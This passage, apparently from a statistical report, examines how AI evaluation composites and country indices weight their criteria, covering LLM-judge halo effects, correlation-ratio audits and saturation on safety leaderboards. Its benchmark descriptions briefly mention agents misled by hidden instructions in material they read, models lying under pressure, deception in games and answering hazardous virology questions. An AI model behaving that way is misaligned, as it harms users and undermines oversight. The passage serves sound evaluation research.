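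A halo effect would produce this result, but other things could have contributed. Workers who rated everything together also gave fewer extreme ratings, and the variance across texts on a single criterion fell by 21% and 11%. The separate tasks appeared on different days, so changes in a worker's mood or attention could have spread those ratings out. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again a short time later.

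Ito and Kashima also tried to correct the joint ratings by adding each worker's impression of each text to a statistical model. With ten workers rating the reviews, this and a related change raised the correlation between estimated overall quality and the average of 100 separate ratings from 0.31 to 0.60. Results for the individual criteria were mixed, and some got worse for the profiles. A weighted sum needs those individual scores, so collecting them separately seems safer than correcting joint ratings afterwards.

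For LLM judges, separation means sending one request per criterion. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 of the Portuguese essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was exploratory, and random variation between requests could explain part of the drop.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two approaches on a broader mix of material, including chatbot answers, health advice, dialogues and essays by learners of English. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each made about 5,000 judgments, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric in one request. The study measured agreement with human labels, and its comparisons of the two approaches don't include correlations between criteria, so it tests halo effects only indirectly.

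| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the whole rubric, minus accuracy one criterion at a time (points) | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same, leaving out the learner essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Judgments that differed between the two approaches | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Cost of separate requests relative to the whole rubric | 1.82 times | 1.79 times | 1.23 times |

Accuracy hardly depended on the approach. The clearest differences were on the learner essays, where Luna and Gemini were about six points more accurate with the whole rubric. On HelpSteer2, which is closer to what concerns AI evaluators, using the whole rubric made no difference for Luna, lowered Gemini's accuracy by 4.5 points and raised DeepSeek's by 2.5, but neither change remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, no judge's accuracy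 changed by more than half a point.

Accuracy was similar across approaches, but many individual judgments changed. Repeating an identical whole-rubric request on a sample changed 7% to 14% of judgments, and switching approaches changed 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points more on the same sample. The whole-rubric runs came eight days later, so an unannounced model update may have contributed to the changes.

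The human labels limit what the comparison can show about halo. If the people who rated HelpSteer2 let one impression affect all their ratings, a judge that did the same would agree with them more often, and removing its halo would make it look less accurate. Agreement with those labels is also a weak test, because always predicting the same rating matches 60.0% of them, more than any of the three judges matched with either approach.

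Using several judges may not help much, because judges often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven datasets with graded ratings. If fluency raises every judge's ratings, averaging those ratings doesn't reduce its influence.

Rubrics are also getting longer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based evaluation, warns that each added criterion gives criteria more ways to interfere with one another. Five criteria form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. But the survey also notes that some criteria depend on others, and that a plain weighted sum ignores this, so it can give a response credit it hasn't earned. A clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis should probably earn nothing for clarity. Someone who scores each criterion separately needs to build that dependence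 into the formula that combines the scores.

Asking for each rating in a separate request doesn't remove every source of halo, because the judge still reads the whole answer and its fluency can raise the rating for honesty. For factual accuracy, Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting the answer into individual claims and checking each one. The score is then the share of claims that are true, so a good impression of the whole answer can affect it much less.

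## Audits of published indices outside AI

Anyone who has the criterion scores and the composite scores can calculate how much each criterion influenced the ranking. Statisticians working with the European Commission have done this for several well-known indices of countries and universities. Paruolo and colleagues audited six and found that the published weights rarely matched the measured importance of the criteria. Researchers later tried to close the gap by changing the weights, but this often produced trade-offs between criteria that no one would choose.

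### Estimating the correlation ratio

Paruolo and colleagues measure importance by the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. For a criterion *x*ᵢ and a composite *Y*, it is

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *x*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

where E[*Y* | *x*ᵢ] is the average composite among countries with a given score on the criterion. As noted earlier, the ratio gives the average proportional fall in the composite's variance if one could fix the criterion. Hardly any two countries have exactly the same score, so the auditor estimates these averages with a curve:

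1. Plot each country's composite against its score on the criterion.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the points.
3. Read off the height of the curve at each country's score, and calculate the variance of these heights.
4. Divide by the variance of the composites.

Paruolo and colleagues drew the curve by fitting a straight line around each point, counting nearby countries more than distant ones. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly a country's influence fades with distance. With a very large bandwidth, the curve becomes a single straight line and the ratio equals the squared correlation. With a very small one, the curve runs through almost every point and the ratio approaches 1, even if the criterion is unrelated to the composite. One of their two methods for choosing the bandwidth was to leave out each country in turn and find the bandwidth that best predicted the omitted countries'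 composite scores.

Fitting a curve instead of a straight line matters when the relation is nonlinear. Suppose three models refuse 0%, 50% and 100% of borderline requests and have composite scores of 40, 80 and 40. The linear correlation between refusal rate and composite score is zero, but the correlation ratio is 1 because the refusal rate fully determines the composite score.

Correlation ratios add up to more than 1 when the criteria overlap. In the 2009 Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations measure of health, education and income, the four ratios are 0.80, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.84, which total 3.23. Countries where people live long also tend to be rich and well educated, so life expectancy alone predicts most of what the other criteria would add. The correlation ratio counts all of this overlap for each criterion, instead of dividing it among them as the variance share does.

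### Declared and measured importance in six indices

The next table lists some of the criteria in each index. The fifth column shows each ratio divided by the total for its index, which makes the ratios comparable with the weights.

| Index | Criterion | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio | Share of total | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 20% | 0.88 | 19% | 0.36 |
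| | Performance per staff member | 10% | 0.76 | 17% | |
| *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, 2008 | Survey of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% | 0.42 |
| | Survey of recruiters | 10% | 0.54 | 24% | |
| | Teachers per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% | |
| HDI, 2009 | GDP per head | 33% | 0.84 | 26% | 0.63 |
| | School enrolment | 11% | 0.81 | 25% | |
| HDI, 2010 | Income per head | 33% | 0.90 | 34% | 0.07 |
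| | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.84 | 32% | |
| Index of African Governance | Rule of law and corruption | 20% | 0.76 | 26% | 0.34 |
| | Human development | 20% | 0.50 | 17% | |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 30% | 0.64 | 59% | 0.91 |
| | Sustainable world | 30% | 0.06 | 6% | |

The discrepancy in the last column is the largest gap between a criterion's declared and measured importance, both relative to the criterion with the highest weight:

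discrepancy = max |*w*ᵢ/*w*₁ − *S*ᵢ/*S*₁|

In the 2009 HDI, enrolment has a third of GDP's weight but 96% of its measured importance (0.81/0.84), so the discrepancy is 0.96 − 0.33, or 0.63. If several criteria share the highest weight, the formula uses the one with the highest correlation ratio as the reference.

Paruolo and colleagues conclude that when all the criteria rank countries in much the same way, as in the 2009 HDI, "the weights are little more than cosmetic". The four HDI criteria had an average correlation of 0.74. If every pair had that correlation and all four had the same spread, the published weights and equal weights would give composites with a correlation of 0.995. But the weights still determine how much a country's score rises when it improves on one criterion. One rescaled point of life expectancy adds three times as much to the 2009 index as one rescaled point of enrolment,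 although the two criteria have almost identical correlation ratios. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that a country could use the correlation ratio to help decide what to improve. The weight is a better guide for that purpose, unless improving one criterion also improves the others.

In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, some criteria have strong negative correlations with each other, as low as −0.62, and partly cancel out. "Sustainable world" has the same weight as "sustainable use of resources" but less than a tenth of its measured importance. After discussions with the auditors, the developers revised the index, and Paruolo and colleagues considered the 2010 version much better.

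The discrepancy formula exaggerates some mismatches because the correlation ratio depends on the square of the weight. If two uncorrelated criteria have equal variances and weights in the ratio 2:1, their correlation ratios are in the ratio 4:1, and the formula gives a discrepancy of 0.25 even though nothing has distorted the weights. This affects one of the audit's main criticisms of the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, that teachers per student counts for much less than it should. Teachers per student has half the weight of the survey of academics and 26% of its measured importance, about what squaring alone would produce. The survey of recruiters has a quarter of the weight of the survey of academics and two thirds of its measured importance, which squaring can't explain.

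### Weights that would deliver the stated importance

If the published weights don't produce the intended importance, other weights might. Paruolo and colleagues call the search for them the inverse problem, and solve it exactly for straight-line relations. The required weights are proportional to

Σ⁻¹*g*

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances, and *g* lists the square root of each criterion's target importance multiplied by its standard deviation. For z-scored criteria, this is the formula that Beauducel and Kock later proposed. There is only one solution, so if it includes a negative weight, no set of positive weights can meet the targets.

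Two criteria are enough to show why this happens. Suppose helpfulness and honesty are z-scored, have a correlation *r*, and have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Their covariances with the composite are

- Helpfulness: *w*₁ + *rw*₂
- Honesty: *rw*₁ + *w*₂

Helpful models tend to be honest, so even if honesty has a weight of zero, its covariance with the composite is *r* times that of helpfulness, where *r* is the correlation between the two scores. Its squared correlation with the composite is then *r*² times that of helpfulness, and any positive weight on honesty raises this proportion. If *r* is 0.9, honesty has at least 81% of the importance of helpfulness unless its weight is negative. An evaluator who wanted it to have half would need weights of 2.13 for helpfulness and −1.13 for honesty, which would penalize honesty.

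For the five indices in their audit that use weighted sums, Paruolo and colleagues tried to find weights that would give each component its intended relative importance. Four of the indices needed negative weights. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with all weights positive, and that solution is strange. The developers meant "sustainable world" and "sustainable use of resources" to be equally important, but their weights are 0.41 and 0.16, so one point of the first makes up for 2.6 points of the second. Personal development, meant to be half as important as either, gets 0.19.

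Paruolo and colleagues advise index developers to stop presenting weights as measures of importance and to publish each criterion's measured importance instead. They also suggest keeping strongly conflicting criteria separate, or replacing the weighted sum with a Condorcet-type rule.

### Separating a criterion's own contribution

A high correlation ratio can come from a criterion's own scores or from its correlation with other criteria. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) separate the two in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*. They predict the criterion's scores from all the other criteria and subtract the prediction, leaving the part that the others can't explain. They then fit a curve of the composite against this remainder. The proportion of the composite's variance that the curve explains is the criterion's own contribution, and the rest of the correlation ratio comes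 from its correlation with the other criteria.

For the four invented models from the earlier sections, the straight-line version gives harmlessness a squared correlation of 0.58 with the composite at equal weights. Its own contribution is only 0.004 of this, and almost all of the rest comes from its negative correlation with helpfulness.

Becker and colleagues treat a negative correlated part as a warning that a criterion conflicts with the others. But a conflicting criterion can also have a positive correlated part. This happens in the four-model example, where the correlation is negative but the correlation ratio does not reflect its sign.

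### Optimized weights

Becker and colleagues also search for better weights by computer, which allows for curved relations. The algorithm repeatedly changes the weights and recalculates every correlation ratio to find the weights that bring each criterion's share of the total closest to its target. They tested this on the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. They used the index's published weights as the targets.

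| Component | Published weight | Measured share | Optimized weight | Measured share, positive weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional and legal setting | 0.20 | 0.209 | 0.12 | 0.187 |
| Reporting practices | 0.40 | 0.303 | 1.30 | 0.372 |
| Safeguards and quality controls | 0.20 | 0.276 | −0.46 | 0.255 |
| Enabling environment | 0.20 | 0.211 | 0.05 | 0.185 |

The optimized weights met the targets exactly, but the weight on safeguards was negative, so a country would lose points by strengthening them. One point on reporting practices would also make up for 26 points on the enabling environment, compared with two under the published weights. When Becker and colleagues required every weight to be positive, the algorithm put almost all the weight on reporting practices. The measured shares still came fairly close to the targets, because the other three components correlate with reporting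 practices.

Becker and colleagues take this to suggest that the index could do without the three other components. But in their own ranking, which puts nearly all the weight on reporting practices, South Africa drops 31 places out of 58 and Algeria rises 18. Those three components therefore contained a good deal of information about some countries, even though they added little to the overall pattern.

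The Good Country Index rates 125 countries on their contribution to the rest of the world. Its component for international peace and security correlates negatively with the others and had only 1.7% of the total measured importance, against a target of 14.3%. The algorithm reached the target by giving this component a negative weight, so a country that became more peaceful would score lower.

Optimization worked much better on the Water Retention Index, which rates how well 4,789 European river basins hold water. The five criteria are weakly correlated, and with equal weights their measured shares ranged from 10% to 31%. Positive weights between 0.10 and 0.29 gave each criterion exactly 20%. A water expert would still have to decide whether a point for groundwater should be worth nearly three points for slope.

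Becker and colleagues warn against applying optimized weights blindly and recommend using them to learn how an index behaves. *Weighting*, a chapter in the documentation of the index-building software COINr, adds that the search for optimized weights may fail and that users may not understand the weights it finds. The software can optimize only one level of an index at a time, and adjusting the weights of criteria within categories changes the balance between the categories. A leaderboard that averages benchmarks into categories and then averages the categories would have the same problem.

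The Global Innovation Index uses a simpler version of this approach. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the index's developers agreed with the auditors in 2012 to use only weights of 0.5 and 1, and to describe them as scaling coefficients, not as statements of importance. The weights are meant to make criteria in the same group explain similar amounts of the variance in the group's scores. The auditors look for any criterion that explains less than 9% of that variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3.

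In 2025 two of the 78 criteria fell below this level, but the auditors recommended monitoring rather than removing them, because both fit the concept of innovation well. A third criterion, which favors countries with young populations, has a correlation of −0.76 with the overall index, the same correlation as for harmlessness in the four-model example. The auditors warned that such a criterion makes it harder to tell countries apart and makes the ranking more sensitive to the weights. They acknowledged that it captures future potential, particularly in Africa, that other criteria may miss.

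### Equal importance and the price of a year of life

An index's criteria can have nearly the same measured importance as declared and still be traded off at unacceptable rates. The 2010 HDI had the smallest discrepancy between declared and measured importance in the audit by Paruolo and colleagues. Its three criteria were weighted equally, and their measured importance was nearly equal. But in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), the economist Martin Ravallion calculated that it valued an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and $8,800 in Qatar.

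The difference comes largely from the formula. The 2010 HDI is a geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, so the exchange rate between life expectancy and income is the income score divided by the life expectancy score. If a country scores 0.8 on both, an equal gain in its income score offsets a small loss in its life expectancy score. If its income score is only 0.08, a tenth of that gain is enough. The implied monetary value of a year of life is therefore low in the poorest countries.

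The correlation ratio can't detect this problem. Paruolo and colleagues recalculated the 2010 index as a plain average of the three scores and found that the balance between the criteria hardly changed. Both versions pass the audit, even though the exchange rate between scores is constant in the plain average and varies enormously from country to country in the geometric mean.

Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, argues that most users won't realize how little weight the index's new version puts on longevity in poor countries, and proposes an alternative formula. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the type of index Ravallion proposed has better trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly, so index builders need to examine both.

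### Auditing a few dozen AI models

This kind of audit would be easy to run on an AI leaderboard, because it requires only the published scores and no knowledge of how the evaluator chose the weights. It could show, for example, that a safety criterion with a stated weight of 30% has almost no relation to the ranking.

The result would describe only the models on the leaderboard. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2016) state in *Optimising Composite Indicators with Sensitivity Analysis* that a criterion's importance depends on the sample. Adding the very unsafe model E to the four invented models, with equal weights on raw scores, reduces the squared correlation between helpfulness and the composite from nearly 1 to 0.22. The correlation between harmlessness and the composite changes from −0.76 to 0.78, although its square only moves from 0.58 to 0.60. The safer models ranked lower before E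 was added, and now they tend to rank higher.

Small samples also make fitted curves unreliable. The Index of African Governance had data for 53 countries, and the correlation ratio for participation and human rights ranged from 0.43 to 1.00 depending on the bandwidth. For income in the 2010 HDI, with 169 countries, it ranged only from 0.89 to 0.93. Paruolo and colleagues also note that small samples make it harder to detect that a relation is curved. With 30 AI models, the ordinary correlation and a scatter plot are safer than a fitted curve.

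The correlation across the 30 models on a finished leaderboard describes that leaderboard exactly, but it is much less reliable for predicting how much a criterion will matter among future models. If the 30 models were a random sample, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.85, so the squared correlation could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.72. The Global Innovation Index's threshold of 0.3 would be of little use, because a correlation among 30 models has to exceed 0.36 to differ significantly from zero. Real leaderboards often include several versions of the same model, which makes their correlations even less reliable for prediction than those from a random sample.

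Thirty models are also too few for calculating weights when the criteria overlap heavily. Suppose helpfulness and honesty have a correlation of 0.9 in the sample, and an evaluator wants honesty to be 90% as important as helpfulness. On z-scored criteria, the inverse formula gives honesty 25% of the total weight. But the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.80 to 0.95, and honesty's weight falls from 38% to −3% over that range.

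## Saturation and floor effects on AI leaderboards

An audit of a leaderboard can be out of date within months, even if the formula stays the same, because AI models improve quickly. A test *saturates* when scores crowd near the top of its scale, and a *floor effect* occurs when they crowd near the bottom because nearly every model fails. In both cases, the test adds almost the same amount to every model's raw average and stops affecting the order, while tests whose scores still vary gain influence.

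### HELM Safety in November and May

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five tests with equal weights. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and Anthropic Red Team uses prompts from conversations in which people tried to provoke bad behavior. BBQ tests for social bias. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones.

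The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected the scores of six models in November 2025. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives scores, retrieved at the end of May, for eight later models. The next table shows what each test contributed on the two dates, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Test | Range, November | SD | Variance share | Range, May | SD | Variance share |
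|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 40–98 | 21.3 | 82% | 47–99 | 17.8 | 33% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 92–100 | 2.7 | 9% | 81–100 | 6.6 | 8% |
| BBQ | 93–99 | 2.0 | 5% | 14–100 | 30.5 | 48% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 96–100 | 1.5 | 4% | 89–99 | 4.0 | 3% |
| XSTest | 95–99 | 1.2 | under 1% | 46–97 | 17.0 | 8% |

In November, four of the five tests had nearly saturated, and HarmBench accounted for 82% of the variance despite having 20% of the nominal weight. The average ranked the six models as HarmBench did, except for two models whose HarmBench scores were one point apart.

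By May, BBQ's share had risen from 5% to 48%. The rise probably reflects answer formatting and has little to do with prejudice, because HELM marks BBQ by exact match and counts an answer in an unexpected format as wrong. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 96 and guessing among the three options would get about 33. Gemini 3.1 Pro's published average of 0.87 equals the mean of its other four scores, so it evidently excludes the zero. The May figures in the table omit the model for that reason. Mistral's model scored 14, also below chance, but its average of 0.67 includes that score. Without it, the average would be about 0.8.

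The institute's seven reviewers see these averages but grade the companies using their own weights, so the mistake, if it is one, doesn't automatically affect the grades. A reader who took the 20% weights at face value would still have been wrong in a different way on each date.

A test can also saturate for the best models while still dominating a raw average. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *HarmBench*, three benchmark catalog entries that each cover 81 models, all list their test as saturated. Yet HarmBench accounted for a third of the variance in May, because the weaker models still failed many of its prompts. It was almost no help to a buyer choosing between GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 Max, which both scored 99.

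### Sampling error near the ceiling

Rescaling a saturated test gives it back its influence, but much of what it then contributes may be chance. A model's score depends partly on which prompts the test happens to include. If a model handles a proportion *p* of all possible prompts safely and the test uses *n* of them, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 97.5% on 500 prompts has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The harmlessness scores of the four invented models from the earlier sections have a mean of 97.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1. On a large leaderboard with the same mean and spread, the variance would be 1.25, and sampling error would account for 0.49 of it, or 39%.

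Sampling error makes up a larger share of the variance in scores as models improve. If every model's rate of harmful responses fell to a tenth, the real differences between models would shrink by a factor of 10, and their variance by a factor of 100. The variance of the sampling error would shrink only by a factor of about 10, so it would then make up 87% of the total.

In a raw average with weights of 0.5, an error of 0.7 points in harmlessness moves the composite by 0.35 points, which hardly matters when models differ by several points in helpfulness. Min-max normalization over the four models makes one point of harmlessness count as much as 10 points of helpfulness, so the same error now counts as much as 7. Two equally harmless models would typically differ by about 1 point through chance alone, which is equivalent to 10 points of helpfulness, and C and D are only 5 points apart in helpfulness.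 Normalization multiplies real differences and errors by the same number, so noise is still 39% of the harmlessness variance, but harmlessness now has enough influence for the noise to change the ranking.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because evaluators normally give every model the same prompts. If the models tend to fail on the same ones, part of the error is shared and cancels out in a comparison.

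Tests also differ in their number of prompts. At a score of 98%, the standard error is 1.4 points on SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 prompts, and 0.4 points on Anthropic Red Team, which has 995. An evaluator who stretched both to the same range would treat them as equally informative. In the invented example, reducing noise from 39% of the variance to 10% would take about 2,900 prompts instead of 500.

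### The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index

The Risk Index shows how a plain average behaves when its tests have very different spreads. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from a research nonprofit, introduced it in late 2025 as part of a dashboard of AI performance. The index is the average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

- Agent Red Teaming measures how often attackers can make an AI agent misbehave, for example with instructions hidden in the material it reads.
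- The refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test contains expert questions that a model should decline to answer because the answers could help someone cause great harm.
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, provides a measure of miscalibration, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.
- MASK measures how easily pressure makes a model say things that it doesn't believe.
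- Machiavelli measures deception in 30 text-based games.
- TextQuests Harm, as Hugging Face's *TextQuests* explains, counts specific harmful actions in text adventure games and averages the result across games.

The Future of Life Institute copied the following scores from the dashboard on May 15, 2026.

| Model | Red teaming | Virology | Miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests | Index |
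|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | – | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
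| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.3 |

A virology score of 100 almost certainly means that the model refused none of the questions, since low totals are good and the Center for AI Safety describes the test as measuring how useful a model is at answering them. The institute, however, describes the score as a refusal rate, which would make 100 the best result.

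Qwen has no red-teaming result, so its index is the average of its other five tests. This is equivalent to giving it a red-teaming score of 56.3, its average on those tests. Five of the seven models with a red-teaming result did worse than that. If Qwen had DeepSeek's red-teaming score of 90.9, it would drop from fifth place to seventh.

The next table gives the audit for the other seven models, which have complete results. Each test has a nominal weight of 16.7%. The last column shows what the shares would be if all seven models had the same virology score and nothing else changed.

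| Test | SD | Variance share | Correlation with the index | Share if virology scores were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 24.6 | 30% | 0.78 | 0% |
| Red teaming | 19.9 | 23% | 0.77 | 36% |
| Miscalibration | 15.3 | 22% | 0.95 | 28% |
| MASK | 18.5 | 19% | 0.67 | 31% |
| Machiavelli | 4.2 | 4% | 0.66 | 6% |
| TextQuests | 6.8 | 1% | 0.13 | −2% |

Machiavelli and TextQuests together have a third of the nominal weight but contribute less than 6% of the variance. If the Center for AI Safety removed both, the order of the seven models would stay the same. Mistral's high score accounts for three quarters of the variance in Machiavelli, and Grok's low score accounts for the same share in TextQuests. A low TextQuests score doesn't necessarily mean a model is safer, since an agent that gets stuck early in a game may have fewer chances to do harm.

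The correlations between the tests explain why TextQuests does worst of all, although its scores vary more than Machiavelli's.

| | Virology | Red teaming | Miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 0.30 | | | | |
| Miscalibration | 0.74 | 0.69 | | | |
| MASK | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.53 | | |
| Machiavelli | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.54 | |
| TextQuests | 0.60 | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.49 | 0.04 |

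TextQuests correlates negatively with red teaming and MASK, so it partly offsets them in the combined score. Converting all six tests to z-scores would raise Machiavelli's share to 19% but TextQuests' only to 6%, without changing the models' ranking. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.69 would run from −0.13 to 0.95 even if the seven models were a random sample.

Virology accounts for the largest share of the variance, but it doesn't separate most of the models. Gemini, DeepSeek, GLM and Mistral all scored between 98.4 and 100, which is a difference of less than 0.3 points in the index. Among those four, virology accounts for under 2% of the variance. Its influence comes mainly from Claude and Grok, which answered fewer than half of the questions, and to a lesser extent from GPT-5.5. A variance share for the whole leaderboard can therefore hide a floor effect among more than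 half of the models.

The virology test also largely determines which model leads. Claude is 7.5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, and 7.0 of those points come from this test. Grok ranks third despite having one of the worst red-teaming results, because its virology score is 54.5 points lower than GLM's. Without the virology test, GLM would be ahead of Grok.

If the companies taught every model to refuse these questions, it would be very good for safety, but Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 would shrink to about half a point. Red teaming would supply 36% of the variance in the index instead of 23%, so a good result there would count for more. A company that had done well on virology from the start would lose its advantage in the index.

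Miscalibration may also shrink because models get more answers right. A model that always claims to be 90% confident has a calibration error of 80 points if it gets 10% of the answers right and 40 points if it gets 50% right. Calibration error can therefore improve as models get larger, although the Future of Life Institute values these tests for measuring traits that don't automatically improve that way.

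Miscalibration accounts for 22% of the variance in today's index and has the highest correlation with the total, but removing it would not change the order of the seven models. Removing MASK, which accounts for less of the variance, would move Grok ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini ahead of GLM.

A one-point gain on any of the six tests also offsets a one-point loss on any other. A model can make up for answering 10 more of every 100 hazardous virology questions by reducing its calibration error on academic questions by 10 points, a trade few people would accept if it were stated explicitly.

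### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index mainly measures capability, but one component comes close to measuring honesty. In this component, a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, the company Artificial Analysis tests AI models on factual questions. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

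In version 4 of the index, from January 2026, accuracy and hallucination rate each had a weight of 6.25%. Across three leading models, accuracy ranged from 43% to 54% and the hallucination rate from 58% to 88%. The 11-point range in accuracy could move the index by about 0.7 points and the 30-point range in hallucination rate by about 1.9, so hallucination rate had nearly three times the effect at the same weight.

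Version 5 gives accuracy a weight of 10% and non-hallucination (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. With the same three models, accuracy could move the index by 1.1 points and hallucination by 1.5. The change brings the two effects closer together, though someone who saw only the weights would think that accuracy had become twice as influential as hallucination. One point of accuracy used to offset one point of hallucination, and now it offsets two.

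Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives all the weights for version 5.0.1. The last column of the next table shows how far sampling error in each test could typically move the index. These estimates assume a score of 50%, where the error is largest, and treat every task as pass or fail.

| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks | Sampling error in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
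| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | – |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 0.10 |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 0.25 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 0.65 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 0.62 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 0.90 |
| | CritPt, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 0.79 |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 3,000 | 0.09 |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | about 1,500 | 0.06 |
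| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 0.16 |

Excluding AA-Briefcase, the sampling errors combine to about 1.5 index points. Coding and science have half the weight but account for 95% of the sampling variance, because their tests have so few tasks. Artificial Analysis runs most of the small tests three or five times. This reduces the random variation between attempts, but not the effect of choosing these 40 physics problems rather than another 40. Since all the models face the same tasks, differences between models are more reliable than you would expect from these figures.

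Saturation on one criterion can make another less reliable. The non-hallucination score, for example, will get noisier as models learn more facts, because it is calculated only from the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. There are 1,500 such questions at 50% accuracy but only 150 at 95%, which raises the standard error from 1.3 percentage points to as much as 4.1.

Most of the tests produce percentages, and the index adds these up without rescaling. AA-Briefcase is different because it produces an Elo rating, a number that rises as judges prefer a model's work to that of other models in head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts it with two fixed anchors:

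normalized score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Normalized scores below 0 become 0, and those above 1 become 1. GPT-5.5 at a medium setting is fixed at 1000 Elo points, which gives it a normalized score of 0.25. The normalized score has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, as much as 7.5 points of accuracy on AA-Omniscience. On the usual Elo scale, judges prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time when it has a 100-point lead.

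An Elo rating has no natural ceiling, so the test can't saturate until models reach the upper anchor of 2500. New models change the ratings of old ones, so Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in the index on the day each model joins. Raschka (2026) points out that the published rating can change later, so anyone who recalculates the index from current figures may get a slightly different total. The company also reserves the right to move the anchors as models improve. Raising the upper anchor from 2500 to 3000 would reduce the effect of every Elo point by a fifth, while the published weight stayed at 15%.

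Floor effects now look like a bigger problem for this index than saturation. In Raschka's snapshot of November 2, 2026, Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Science has a quarter of the weight, but if models all scored between 0 and 13 on it, their science scores could separate their totals by at most 3.3 points, compared with about 10 for an equally weighted category where they scored between 0 and 40.

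Strict marking lowers scores further. A code change in FrontierCode gets zero if it fails any check that would block its acceptance, and GDP.pdf gives credit only for answers that meet every criterion. AutomationBench-AA gives zero for any task in which the model breaks a rule, such as by changing something it should have left alone. This is one of the few places where the index doesn't let good work make up for harm. But AutomationBench-AA has a weight of only 5%, so a model that broke a rule in every task would lose at most 5 points overall.

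### Replacing saturated tests

Evaluators usually respond to saturation with a harder test, which works better than rescaling because it produces new information. Suppose an evaluator replaces the harmlessness test in the four-model example with 500 harder prompts, every model's failure rate rises tenfold, and the weights stay at 0.5.

| Model | Helpfulness | Old harmlessness score | New harmlessness score | Old composite | New composite |
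|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 98 | 80 | 74 | 65 |
| B | 60 | 99 | 90 | 79.5 | 75 |
| C | 75 | 97 | 70 | 86 | 72.5 |
| D | 80 | 96 | 60 | 88 | 70 |

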